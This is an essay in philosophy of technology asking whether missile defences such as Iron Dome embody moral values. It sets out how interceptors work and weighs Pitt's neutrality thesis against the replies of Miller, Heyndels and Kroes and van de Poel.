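# Can a Defensive Weapon Embody Values?

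## What a defensive weapon does and what "having values" could mean

A missile defence is a weapon system that detects incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft and tries to destroy them before they reach their target. The first automatic version, the American Mark 56, dates from the Second World War. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that at least 89 countries have automatic air defences. Many of these systems can pick a target and fire at it without a person choosing each shot. The people who build and run them still describe them in moral language, as protectors of life. Philosophers disagree over whether such language can be literally true of a machine. On one view, the neutrality thesis, only people and their uses of artefacts have values, not the artefacts themselves.

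### What "saves lives" can mean

Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets, is the usual example. Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defence organisation, said in *Missile Defense in Israel*, an interview published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the system "saves thousands of lives" and that human lives have the highest priority. In *How Israel is Redefining Aerial Defense*, the Israeli military's spokesperson said about air defence in general that every successful interception "means lives protected".

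Remarks like these combine several claims. One is that Israel built the system to protect people. Another is about how many rockets it has destroyed. A third is about what would have happened without it, which is much harder to establish because a rocket that an interceptor destroyed might have hit nobody. Patel was talking about Israeli lives, while Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) argue in *The Irony of the Iron Dome* that the system has spared Palestinian civilians too. The priorities Patel speaks of are those of officials.

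A high interception rate does not show how many people would have died without the defences, as Iran's ballistic missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024 illustrate. Iron Dome cannot stop such missiles, so Israel relied on its larger Arrow and David's Sling systems, with help from American ships. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, estimate that the defences stopped 80 to 85 per cent of the missiles they engaged. They accept that the interceptions reduced the damage, but attribute the low damage mainly to other factors: the missiles were inaccurate and carried conventional warheads, the public had time to take shelter, and Iran did not concentrate its fire on crowded areas.

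### One rocket, from launch to debris

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 Tamir interceptor missiles. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page last revised in 2021, one battery can defend up to 150 square kilometres, and one Tamir costs roughly $40,000 to $50,000. Suppose someone in Gaza fires an unguided rocket towards an Israeli town.

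The radar sends out radio signals and picks up their reflection from the rocket. Repeated reflections give a track, which is a record of the object's position, speed and direction. The software then has to classify the object. Air defences generally do this from trajectory and velocity, as SIPRI explains, and operators add the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft so that the system has zones where it is safe to shoot. Many missile defences also send an electronic query, and an answer confirms that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't answer is not necessarily hostile. Rockets are fairly easy to classify. Drones are harder, and an observer quoted in The Algemeiner's *Israeli Air Defense Operators Learn from Wars Near and Far* said that they are difficult to tell from helicopters flying similar routes.

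Iron Dome's software next predicts where the rocket will land by extending its arc to the ground, which is possible because the rocket is unguided. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg call the probable landing area the "polygon". The system prepares to intercept if the polygon contains a populated place, and lets the rocket fall if it contains only open ground. This saves interceptors and gives Iron Dome its reputation for thrift. In the summer of 2014, armed groups launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells into Israel. By CSIS's figures, the system identified around 800 as threats to population centres and shot down 735 of those.

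When a rocket does threaten a town, the control software works out how to hit it. *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, an article in the defence trade publication Defense Update, describes the software generating more than 800 candidate solutions for each target within a few seconds, each pairing the rocket with a particular launcher and interceptor. The software looks for a solution that destroys the rocket outside the protected area while avoiding no-fire zones and friendly aircraft.

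Accounts differ on whether a person or the software decides when Iron Dome fires. According to Defense Update, the software recommends a plan and requests permission from the operator, who can approve the plan, choose another or override the system. The Israeli news site Ynet also describes soldiers who have seconds to decide whether to approve firing. An Iron Dome officer quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control* said that some incidents allow "only three to five seconds" and others more. But according to Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018), an account of the system's development, the designers gave the choice to an automated system because rockets and mortars from Gaza would leave less than fifteen seconds. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg likewise write that defences of this type engage targets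 "without human interference".

Both descriptions are probably right, but about different settings. SIPRI distinguishes a mode in which an operator must approve every launch from one in which the system fires by itself while an operator watches and can abort. Which mode Iron Dome uses depends on the kind of threat, how close it is and the wider circumstances. SIPRI adds that there is too little public information on the rules militaries follow here for a detailed comparison.

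Once launched, the Tamir flies towards the planned meeting point on guidance from the ground radar, then switches to its own small radar. Its warhead explodes close to the rocket and tears it apart with fragments. Debris from both falls to the ground. Block (2017), in *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, notes that the manufacturers advertise detonation over neutral ground, and that the debris could kill people below.

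People therefore act at two points. Before any attack, they draw the protected areas, load the flight paths and choose the mode. At the moment of firing, they approve, veto or just watch. The weapon handles detection, tracking, prediction and planning without them.

### A ship's gun, a Patriot battery and the meaning of "autonomous"

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Its task is simpler than Iron Dome's because it protects only the ship. According to SIPRI, the control system checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is travelling. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. SIPRI assumes that guns of this type normally fire under supervision, without approval for each engagement. Watts's submission to the British Parliament, *Written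 Evidence (AIW0014)*, also reports that Phalanx can detect, track and engage targets once a crew has put it in automatic mode. But *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reproduces a 2014 answer to Parliament in which Lord Astor of Hever said that a human must authorise Phalanx to fire. The two statements are consistent if switching on automatic mode counts as authorising the firing that follows.

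The American Patriot is a larger, land-based missile system with a much longer range. It has manual and automatic modes, as Iron Dome does, but it was built to shoot at crewed aircraft, which was not Iron Dome's original role. Bode and Watts examine two cases from the 2003 Iraq War in which Patriots fired on friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts set out five levels of human control over an attack. At the highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking. At the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, they approve a target that the program has selected, and at the fourth, they have a limited time to veto the attack. At the lowest level, they have no part in it. For many close-in systems, the reported time from detection to firing is about six seconds, and Bode and Watts argue that at that speed approval amounts to no more than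 a veto. They therefore class a person who approves a machine-selected target as a supervisor "on the loop", while SIPRI would class the same person as "in the loop", so the meaning of these terms depends on the author.

The International Committee of the Red Cross avoids some of this trouble by defining autonomous weapons by what the machine can do. Its working definition, which Block reports from a 2016 meeting of experts, covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The meeting placed Iron Dome in this class. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same test and explicitly includes systems that operators can override. So an Iron Dome battery can count as an autonomous weapon even when an officer approves every launch.

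Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and object that it is too broad because it also covers landmines. They raise a related problem for the definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2026. That definition covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. Because falling debris can kill people, it would include many systems built only to destroy objects. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg agree that Iron Dome is autonomous but deny that it is a weapon.

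A weapon can meet any of these definitions without much intelligence. Bode and Watts borrow the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which finds its own way around a room but is not very smart. Calling a weapon autonomous does not settle whether it has anything to do with values.

### Four claims about a weapon and a value

A value is something people have reason to consider good or desirable, such as safety or justice. Someone who connects Iron Dome with the value of protecting lives could be making any of four claims.

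The mildest reading of "having values" is that the weapon is useful, meaning only that it helps somebody achieve an aim. The US Army bought two Iron Dome batteries as a stopgap while it worked towards a defence against cruise missiles. If the batteries stopped what the army needed them to stop, they were useful to it, even if the army cared only about its equipment.

Saying that a weapon embodies a value is a bigger claim. According to the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, it means that designers made the weapon to serve that value and that, because of its design, the weapon does serve it when people use it properly. For example, engineers put a safety catch on a rifle to prevent accidental shots, and a soldier who uses the catch correctly fires fewer of them, even if the soldier has no particular interest in safety.

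A weapon can also represent a value in its software. Iron Dome's control system holds a map of protected areas, with a town inside the boundary and empty desert outside it. The boundary stands for people worth protecting because those who drew it meant it to. Representing a value and embodying it can each occur without the other. A safety catch embodies safety without containing any symbol for it. A programmer could also add an estimate of civilian deaths that no other part of the program used, and the number would represent those deaths without affecting what the weapon did.

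Finally, someone might claim that the weapon holds a value as a person does. An interception officer who learns that a rocket has killed campers on ground the map showed as empty may grieve, see that the map was wrong, and press for a new one even if it means using more interceptors. Saying that Iron Dome values life in this sense attributes something like that concern and grasp of reasons to the machine. But Block classes Iron Dome as automated because it cannot learn or make discretionary decisions, so it would not intercept another rocket heading for the same spot unless a person changed the map. This leaves open whether some other machine could hold a value.

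Each claim needs different evidence. Range tests can show that an interceptor is useful for stopping rockets. Showing that it embodies a value also requires knowing what its designers intended. Finding out whether it represents a value requires reading its code, which militaries rarely publish. Philosophers disagree about what would count as evidence that it holds a value.

### Good at its job, and good

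The word "good" causes a similar confusion. An interceptor is good in the functional sense if it hits what its operators fire it at. Engineers can measure this, although the figure depends on what they count. After Iran's attack in April 2024, an Israeli military spokesperson claimed that 99 per cent of the drones and missiles had been stopped. Fetter and Wright get 97 per cent if they include the drones and the missiles that failed on their own, but 80 to 87 per cent for the ballistic missiles that threatened Israel.

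Even that figure is for the whole defence, and a single interceptor may succeed less often. If each interceptor has a probability *p* of hitting and a crew fires two at every missile, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)², assuming that one miss does not make another more likely. An overall rate of 80 to 85 per cent then requires a *p* of only about 0.55 to 0.6.

No such figure shows that the interceptor is morally good. The same battery could hit just as often beside a town as beside a depot from which an army is shelling civilians, but most people would judge the two uses very differently. A badly made interceptor can also fail while serving a good purpose, such as guarding a school. How well an interceptor works may still matter morally, since people who trust a defence that does not work may take risks they would otherwise avoid, but that moral reason has to be given in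 addition to the hit rate.

Values also differ from norms. A value marks something as worth having or protecting, while a norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do, such as "do not fire into this air corridor". People who share a value can still favour different norms. Two commanders who care equally about the people of a town could disagree over whether to fire at every rocket or save interceptors for rockets heading towards houses.

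Norms can change while the value behind them stays the same. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. As Bode and Watts recount, the United States then loosened its rules of engagement, the orders governing when a commander may use force, in the Persian Gulf. Crew safety had mattered before the attack too. The new rules gave captains more freedom to shoot first to protect it, and in July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board.

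## The view that values belong to people and not to weapons

The neutrality thesis is more popular outside philosophy than inside it. In *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), the philosopher Sybren Heyndels cites a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that technology is neutral, like a hammer, which can be used to build a house or crush a skull. Philosophers of technology mostly reject this view, and few of its supporters have argued for it at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech, who argued in 2014 that artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

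### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as an "endorsement of a preferred state of affairs", by a person or a group, that motivates action. Costa and Andrade (2024) explain in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* that this definition combines a goal with a motive for pursuing it. A mayor who values the safety of a town prefers that no rocket hits it, and for that reason pays for shelters or lobbies for an air defence battery.

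On this definition, it is hard to see how a weapon could have a value. An Iron Dome battery does not prefer an intact school to a ruined one. If its crew switches it off during an attack, they may be betraying the town, but they are not going against any wish of the battery's. Any apparent preference in the machine, such as the order in which it engages targets, comes from people's preferences.

Pitt did not want to rest his case on the definition alone. He wrote that if he simply asserted that artefacts cannot have values, he would "win by default", and that he owed readers an explanation of why they cannot. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, a critical reply, reconstructs the explanation as an argument with two premises:

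1. If artefacts contain values in a non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot do so.
3. Therefore artefacts either contain no values or contain them only trivially.

The trivial sense comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists can never decide when to accept a hypothesis from evidence alone. Engineers choosing between a proven way to cast a concrete ceiling and a much cheaper new one must decide how sure they need to be that the new method is safe. Their answer depends on how much they care about safety and cost, and the finished ceiling reflects that trade-off. The designers of an air defence make a similar trade-off when they decide how closely a track must resemble a rocket's before the software treats it as a threat. Pitt accepts all this but argues that every human decision involves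 values in this way, so the point about ceilings and interceptors is not special to technology.

### The bridge, the stadium and the interceptor

Pitt's best-known challenge concerns the low overpasses across the Long Island parkways. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the New York planner Robert Moses had deliberately built them too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses. In 1999 Bernward Joerges challenged Caro's evidence, and Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper also questioned the story.

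Pitt argues that even if the story were true, any racism would belong to Moses and the bridges would not contain a racist value. He imagines asking someone to point to the value in the plans of an overpass. They might point to the clearance, but that is only the distance between the road and the bridge. The plans contain many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to pick out one of them as a value. Looking at the finished bridge doesn't help, since it consists of bricks, stones and pavement, and values have no colour or weight.

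The same challenge works well for Iron Dome's Tamir interceptor. Its drawings would give the diameter of the body, the mass of the explosive and the distance from a target at which the warhead detonates. None of these numbers is the value of human life. The control software separates towns from open ground, but only by comparing a predicted landing point with a boundary on a map. A programmer could use the same comparison to alert a farmer when a cow leaves a field.

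Pitt also asks whose value an artefact would contain. The president of Virginia Tech may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, the players as a step towards a professional career, and the students as a symbol of everything good about the university. Someone else may think a university should not spend money on football. Pitt argues that it would be arbitrary to choose one of these as the stadium's own value. He says the same of the F-16 fighter, which people use to kill in wars but also admire for its speed, handling and looks.

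People have just as many attitudes toward an interceptor. A family in the rocket's path may value the interceptor for keeping them alive, an engineer for its guidance, and a general for freeing the army to fight elsewhere. People living where the rocket came from may see it as part of the military force opposing them. On Pitt's view, Moshe Patel is reporting one of these attitudes when he says that human lives have the highest priority.

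Someone could reply that the value in an artefact is a special property that no measurement reveals. The philosopher G. E. Moore held a similar view of goodness, which he thought was real but impossible to reduce to natural properties. According to Costa and Andrade, Pitt answers that this turns the claim into a metaphor, because nobody can say where in the object the value is. The reply also implies that the value belongs to the object and not to its makers, which would be a new kind of value that needs explaining.

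### Must anyone be able to find the value?

Miller first argues against the requirement that people be able to identify a value, since a value can be present even if no one can tell. His example is a blind woman who loves archery and collects mementoes of great archers. She may be unable to recognise an excellent archer, but the archer is still excellent. Miller adds that values in technology are often effective because they go unnoticed. An open ban on Black visitors to the beaches would probably have met opposition, but few people noticed the bridges. Similarly, most passers-by give no thought to the bars that divide a city bench into seats and keep homeless people from sleeping on it.

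Heyndels thinks these examples fail. A blind enthusiast might recognise a good archer from the way she talks about the sport or the steadiness of her draw. More importantly, "identifiable" has to mean identifiable by someone with the right knowledge. A programmer could tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but someone who can't program could not. Likewise, if the engineers who wrote secret weapons software can tell which places it favours, it is no objection to Pitt that outsiders can't. Miller would need a value that nobody could identify, but the value in the bench bars is only easy to overlook. Heyndels finds Pitt's requirement vague and does not endorse it, but he is right that Miller has not refuted it.

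Miller's complaint about Pitt's definition is stronger. If a value is an endorsement that motivates someone, it has to be in a mind. A bridge has no mind, so Pitt has settled the matter in advance, though he had promised not to. Costa and Andrade agree, and add that the definition is circular because calling a state of affairs "preferred" already implies that somebody values it. Heyndels thinks Pitt has confused values with valuing, since fairness is something people endorse, not their act of endorsing it.

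Miller also denies that values have to motivate anyone, since a person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any. He prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, according to what people care about or how things ought to be. This definition leaves open whether an object can contain a value, but it may be too broad. A thermostat setting is also a basis for ranking room temperatures by what a household wants, and few people would call it a value.

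Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, keep the core of Pitt's definition but argue that some software satisfies it. They focus on artificial agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting on their surroundings without human intervention. The goal represents a preferred state of the world, and the agent's decisions bring that state closer. To embody a moral value, they argue, an agent needs an internal model that ranks its options by how morally desirable they are. A cash machine reports balances honestly but doesn't embody honesty, because it has no representation of it.

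They cite as evidence tests by Pan and colleagues on a set of 134 text adventure games. The researchers trained one agent only to collect achievements. They gave another a language model that rated how immoral each action was, which made the agent less likely to choose the worse ones. The agent with this "artificial conscience" behaved better than the first in ten of thirteen categories of wrongdoing, and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing.

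Iron Dome falls somewhere between the cash machine and this agent. Its map represents places worth protecting, but no public description suggests that it weighs a death against a broken window. Software that estimated casualties for each option and chose accordingly would come closer to what Swoboda and Lauwaert require. Even then, Pitt could object that having a goal is not the same as endorsing one. Swoboda and Lauwaert themselves say it is very uncertain whether AI can have beliefs or desires, and it is hard to see what an endorsement would be without them.

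### Testing an interceptor part by part

Miller also rejects Pitt's claim that nobody can identify values in artefacts. Sometimes the designers write them down. The design documents for a computer game environment that teaches girls to program named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. In other cases people can ask why a feature is there, as Winner did about the low overpasses. Answering that question takes reasoning, but Miller argues that scientific observation does too. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

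He answers the stadium example by comparing values with money. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars because people collectively believe it is, even if one person disagrees. A flag can likewise stand for a nation even if a few people interpret it eccentrically. Physical features also limit what people can plausibly see in an object. A university that didn't care about football would have built something smaller, and nobody would mistake a dozen dingy benches for a monument to its glory.

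Miller develops the Values-Principle from this. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The bars on the bench are a simple case, if nobody can give another good reason for them. Another comes from Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. Such a design would serve no purpose in an ordinary crematorium, which has to return ashes to families.

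Suppose that the value-laden function of an Iron Dome battery is to protect people from rockets. The motor in its Tamir interceptor is not evidence of that value, because every missile needs a motor, including one meant to destroy a town. The ground radar tracks objects in the sky, which airports and attacking air forces also want to do. The Tamir's small radar and fragmenting warhead are more specialised, since they are suited only to destroying small, fast objects, but a commander could want to do that to protect an unstaffed ammunition depot. Each of these parts could reasonably be justified by something other than protecting human life.

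Parts of the control software fit Miller's principle better. Predicting where a rocket will land is not enough, because thrift also justifies it. The map of populated places is harder to explain by thrift, which is a reason to let some rockets fall but not to stop the ones heading for houses in particular. An owner who cared only about money would protect whatever cost most to replace. A battery with towns on its map therefore satisfies the principle or comes very close. The software's search for a way to destroy the rocket outside the protected area is weaker evidence, since the owner might only want to keep debris off its buildings.

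But people load the map and can load a different one. If the crew replaced the towns with airfields, there would no longer be these grounds for saying that the battery embodies the protection of lives. Miller, following Winner, distinguishes a type of technology from a particular example of it. By that distinction, a particular battery with a particular map may embody the protection of lives even if Iron Dome as a model does not. Pitt would surely answer that if an officer can change the value in an afternoon, it is the officer's value.

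A map is also data, whereas the principle is about physical features. Miller answers a similar objection about road signs and video games by arguing that content always needs some material form, such as paint or a magnetic pattern on a disk, and cannot be sharply separated from it. Heyndels finds this unconvincing. A supporter of neutrality can agree that every message needs a medium and still deny that the medium contains the value.

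The verdict also depends on how one describes the function. If it is "destroying incoming rockets", the radar, warhead and software together have few other uses, but it is less obvious that the function is value-laden. If it is "protecting people", the function is clearly value-laden, but most of the parts have other justifications. Miller gives no rule for choosing between such descriptions. A part that fails his test may still embody values, because he offers the principle as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. He notes that it does not cover an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's, although he thinks the camera may reveal its makers' unspoken judgements about whose needs mattered.

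Pitt also objects that if bus makers had responded to Moses's bridges by selling lower buses, Black passengers could have reached the beach. An attacker who responds to interceptors by firing larger salvoes might likewise undo some of the protection the interceptors were meant to give. Miller replies that this makes consequences an unreliable guide to an artefact's values, but doesn't make the values impossible to identify. He leaves open whether an artefact can embody a value while working against it in practice.

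Even if a battery passes the test, Pitt could call the result trivial. Miller answers that objects outlast the decisions behind them. Attitudes to race in America changed enormously after Moses built his bridges, but on Winner's account the bridges still kept the buses out. Software can last in the same way. In 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal, and the people who maintain such old systems often do not know why the code was written as it was. In an interceptor, this point applies more to a threshold that a programmer set years earlier than to the map, which officers can change quickly. The current crew may not know about the threshold, and an army that buys a battery from abroad also inherits the original designers' trade-offs.

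Miller also thinks the debate has practical consequences. He argues that if a technology contains good values, people should generally prefer it to other solutions. That seems doubtful for air defence. A concrete shelter and an interceptor could both embody the protection of lives, and a city with money for only one would still have to work out which would save more people.

### What the blueprint leaves out

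Heyndels also thinks Pitt is wrong, but for a different reason. Pitt treats an artefact as a mere physical object, fully described by its position, mass and shape. Such a description omits the fact that somebody made it intentionally and for a purpose, which is what makes it an artefact. Heyndels takes this idea of a "dual nature" from Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, and supports it by pointing out that artefacts can malfunction. A Tamir whose warhead fails to explode obeys the laws of physics as much as one that works. It is a dud only because its makers meant it to explode. Engineers routinely describe their products by function, and Heyndels thinks anyone who wants to reduce those descriptions to physics has to show how.

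This seriously weakens the blueprint challenge. Someone who could read only lengths and weights from the plans would find neither a value nor a bridge. Pitt himself identifies one of the numbers as the depth of a roadbed, and the word "roadbed" describes a layer of material by its function. If he can recognise that function because he knows how people build roads, then a historian who knows enough about Moses may be able to recognise a further function in the clearance. Likewise, a reader of the Tamir's drawings who knows that one number is the distance at which the warhead goes off is already relying on more than physics.

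Heyndels argues that ordinary research can investigate functions. Biologists find out what hearts are for. Anthropologists can show that a totem pole strengthens a group's identity even if nobody in the group intended it to. Historians examine what Moses meant to do, and their disagreement does not undermine Heyndels's argument, because they disagree over evidence. On his account, an artefact embodies a moral value if the function its makers originally intended was morally good or bad and most of its later uses deserve the same judgement.

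To apply this to an interceptor, a researcher would study its specifications, the designers' testimony, where armies have placed the batteries, and what the crews have fired at. If most owners stopped defending towns with the batteries and used them to protect artillery instead, the embodied value could change without any change to the hardware. Heyndels also counts what an artefact contributes to a larger system, intended or not, as when a Phalanx gun keeps a warship afloat and so helps it continue firing at others.

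Costa and Andrade answer the stadium example by appealing to function. A chair remains something to sit on, whether someone throws it at a person or politely pulls it out for a guest. Likewise, what an F-16 is for does not depend on the many motives of the people who design or admire it. This is a good reply to the charge that picking out one purpose is always arbitrary, but it works less well for values, because two people can agree about what an interceptor is for and disagree about whether that is good.

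This is also the weak point in Heyndels's argument, which moves from the claim that researchers can identify functions to the claim that they can identify moral values. Researchers might prove from archives that Moses wanted to keep Black people off the beaches, but they could not prove from archives that this was wrong. Most people already agree that it was wrong, so the gap is easy to miss. It is easier to see with Iron Dome. Research can establish what people are judging when they judge an interceptor, but the judgement also needs a moral argument. Costa and Andrade suggest doing without the word "value" here. They allow that Pitt may be right that artefacts do not embody values, but insist that people can still condemn a death camp for the purpose it was built to serve.

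### Which kinds of neutrality survive

Heyndels formulates the strong neutrality thesis as the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values. A single possible counterexample, even an invented one, would refute it, so critics don't have to establish Moses's real motives or show that every artefact has values. Besides the bridges and benches, they cite sea dikes, which engineers build for safety. Someone who keeps Pitt's definition can reject all these examples because none of the objects endorses anything. But then the thesis is true by stipulation, which Pitt said would not be enough. The thesis is very hard to defend on any definition that allows a value to be something other than a state of mind.

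Swoboda and Lauwaert think Pitt is almost alone in taking the thesis so literally, since nobody supposes that values are physically attached to objects. They think most scholars are debating whether a design, by itself, gives any reason to expect its effects to agree with a value. On this reading, neutrality can be tested against evidence, and the answer will vary. An interceptor in a warehouse gives little reason to expect that it will protect people, because its next owner might use it to guard a depot. A battery with a town on its map gives much more reason to expect this. Miller similarly allows that a gun adrift in outer space is neutral, since there is nobody it could help or harm.

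Pitt also had two weaker claims to fall back on. Costa and Andrade report that he put most of his effort into arguing that even if artefacts do embody values, they embody so many that saying so tells us nothing significant. This fails as a general theory, because function can single out some values as more relevant than others. It is still useful as a warning, because an official who announces that a weapon stands for life has not shown that its design serves that value. Pitt's other fallback is that nobody knows whether artefacts contain values because nobody knows what values look like. That is too pessimistic about bridges, but it describes fairly well the position of an outsider who cannot see a weapon's code or specifications.

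Heyndels mentions another weak version, on which artefacts do embody values but these always conflict and cancel out. He doubts that anyone could add up the values, and there is no reason to think that they would cancel out every time. An article from OEB adds a comparison with a ball at rest. The ball may have no forces acting on it, or two equal forces pushing it in opposite directions, in which case it will start to roll as soon as one of them grows. An interceptor that protected a town and encouraged its government to fight would be like the ball with two forces acting on it, and calling it neutral would hide both effects.

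Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, distinguish strong from weak neutrality differently. They were replying to Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that people and artefacts such as guns share in moral agency. They define strong neutrality as the thesis that artefacts are never moral agents, are never responsible for their effects and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. They reject only the last of these claims. Their example is a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, believing that it contains an atomic bomb. Pressing the button kills ten million people if the bomb is there and nobody if the suitcase is empty. The intention is the same in both cases, but anyone who thinks that consequences matter at all will judge the two actions differently.

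Like the suitcase, a loaded launcher affects how people should judge an action, in this case that of an officer who presses the fire button as a rocket approaches a town. Peterson and Spahn can accept this under their weak thesis and still deny that the launcher is an agent or bears any blame. The objections to Pitt do not count against that position, since Miller and Heyndels do not claim that a bridge or an interceptor is a moral agent. But Peterson and Spahn also conclude that artefacts have at most instrumental value, meaning that they are worth something only as a means to an end. The suitcase example does not support that conclusion, because it leaves open whether an artefact's design can embody a value of its own.

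## The view that designers can put a value into a weapon

In *Can technology embody values?* (2014), Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, reject the idea that an artefact can be worth something only as a means to an end. They argue that designers can build a value such as safety into an object, as long as the object then serves that value because of its design. Their chapter directly follows Pitt's defence of neutrality in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a collection edited by Kroes and Verbeek. Van de Poel extended the account to AI systems in 2020.

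### Reasons that come from the weapon

On this account, if something is valuable, people have reason to respond to it positively, for example by admiring, protecting or using it. They may not do so, since people sometimes overlook valuable things and value worthless ones.

A reason to treat an object well does not always show that the object is valuable. Suppose a woman promises to give a friend a clock tomorrow. She now has a reason to guard it against thieves, but that reason comes from her promise, and she would have it even if the clock were junk. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason. If a weapon embodies a value, the reasons for responding positively to it must come from the weapon itself.

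For this reason, van de Poel does not think that designers' aims alone give a weapon a value. Engineers who want to save lives may build an interceptor that fails to launch. Saving lives is then the *intended value*, and people may admire the engineers for it, but they have no reason to admire the interceptor.

The results of using a weapon are not a reliable guide either. Van de Poel gives the example of a self-driving car, where one fatal crash does not show that the car is unsafe, because the driver may have misused it or the circumstances may have been exceptional. Similarly, a town can escape an attack unharmed because the rockets were badly aimed. Safety is then the *realised value*, but the interceptors did not produce it. Results also cannot help anyone assess a weapon before an army uses it.

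The *embodied value* is the one that designers intended and that people bring about when they use the artefact properly. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research on AI ethics, applies the distinction between intended, embodied and realised values and reports a significant gap between the three. One of its examples is explainability, which can lead people to believe, without justification, that an AI system is trustworthy.

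Kroes and van de Poel call the kind of value they have in mind *extrinsic final value*. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. An intrinsic value depends only on the thing itself, while an extrinsic value depends partly on its relations to other things. A mother's wedding ring can have extrinsic final value, since her child may treasure it for its own sake, but only because it was hers. G. E. Moore treated the two distinctions as one in his notion of intrinsic value, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated them in 1983.

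An artefact's value must be extrinsic because its function depends on what people intended, and nobody in this debate thinks a mere physical object has moral value by itself. It must also be final, not just instrumental, because supporters of neutrality already accept that artefacts are useful. Kroes and van de Poel even doubt that usefulness is a value. A knife that cuts well gives nobody a reason to cut, and wanting to cut something is not in itself a reason to do it. By the same argument, an interceptor that is good at hitting aircraft gives its crew no reason to fire at an airliner.

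The guillotine that killed Louis XVI may have final, extrinsic value as a historical object, but its designers did not put that value there. Kroes and van de Poel therefore also require an embodied value to result from the artefact's designed features. Circumstances can still determine whether people realise that value. For example, a good interceptor may stay in a warehouse throughout a war.

### The dike, the bread knife and the pacemaker

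Under the resulting definition, an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value, if using it properly helps to achieve the value, and if it helps *because* they designed it for that.

A sea dike easily meets the definition. Engineers build it to keep people safe from floods, and a well-built dike does. Kroes and van de Poel add that the dike's function, preventing floods, is hard to separate from the value of safety, since the design requirements and legal norms for dikes are based on safety.

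A bread knife, by contrast, does not embody killing, because its designers made it to cut bread, even though someone can kill with it. It does not embody health either, although eating bread may keep people healthy. A badly made pacemaker does not embody human well-being, because it doesn't help patients, even though its designers meant it to.

In 2014, Kroes and van de Poel claimed that meeting these conditions is enough to embody a value, but left open whether it is necessary. In 2020, van de Poel treated both conditions as necessary. The verdicts on the knife and the pacemaker depend on the 2020 version, because otherwise each might embody the value without meeting both conditions.

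A value can also enter a design without being part of the artefact's function. The function of a chemical plant is to make chemicals, but engineers can still design it to make accidents unlikely. This helps with a difficulty in Miller's test, whose result for Iron Dome depended on whether the system's function was described as "destroying rockets" or "protecting people". Iron Dome can embody the protection of people under either description on Kroes and van de Poel's account, as long as its designers aimed to protect people and the features they chose for that purpose work.

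### Three interceptors

Suppose a government orders an interceptor to protect the people of a border town. The engineers choose the radar, warhead and software for that purpose. The crew follows the manual, and the interceptor destroys most of the rockets heading for houses. This case parallels that of the dike, and on the design account the interceptor embodies the value of protecting the residents' lives.

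The word "because" rules out lucky successes. If the interceptor always missed, but the roar of each launch sent people running to their shelters, the town would be safer, as the designers wanted, but not because of anything they had designed for that purpose.

Kroes and van de Poel describe a pacemaker so poor that it is more likely to kill patients than to save them, which makes it easy to judge. A comparable weapon, an interceptor that hits one time in ten, is harder to judge. Even if the crew fires two at each rocket, the chance of at least one hit is only about 19 per cent. But the 2014 definition requires only that the designed features have the potential to "achieve or contribute to" the value, and a 19 per cent chance of stopping a rocket is a contribution.

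That seems too generous, since misplaced trust in the interceptor could cause more deaths than the interceptor prevents. The definition sets no minimum performance, and a minimum hit rate alone would not be enough. A better test would compare the town's expected deaths with and without the interceptor, accounting for any change in how people behave.

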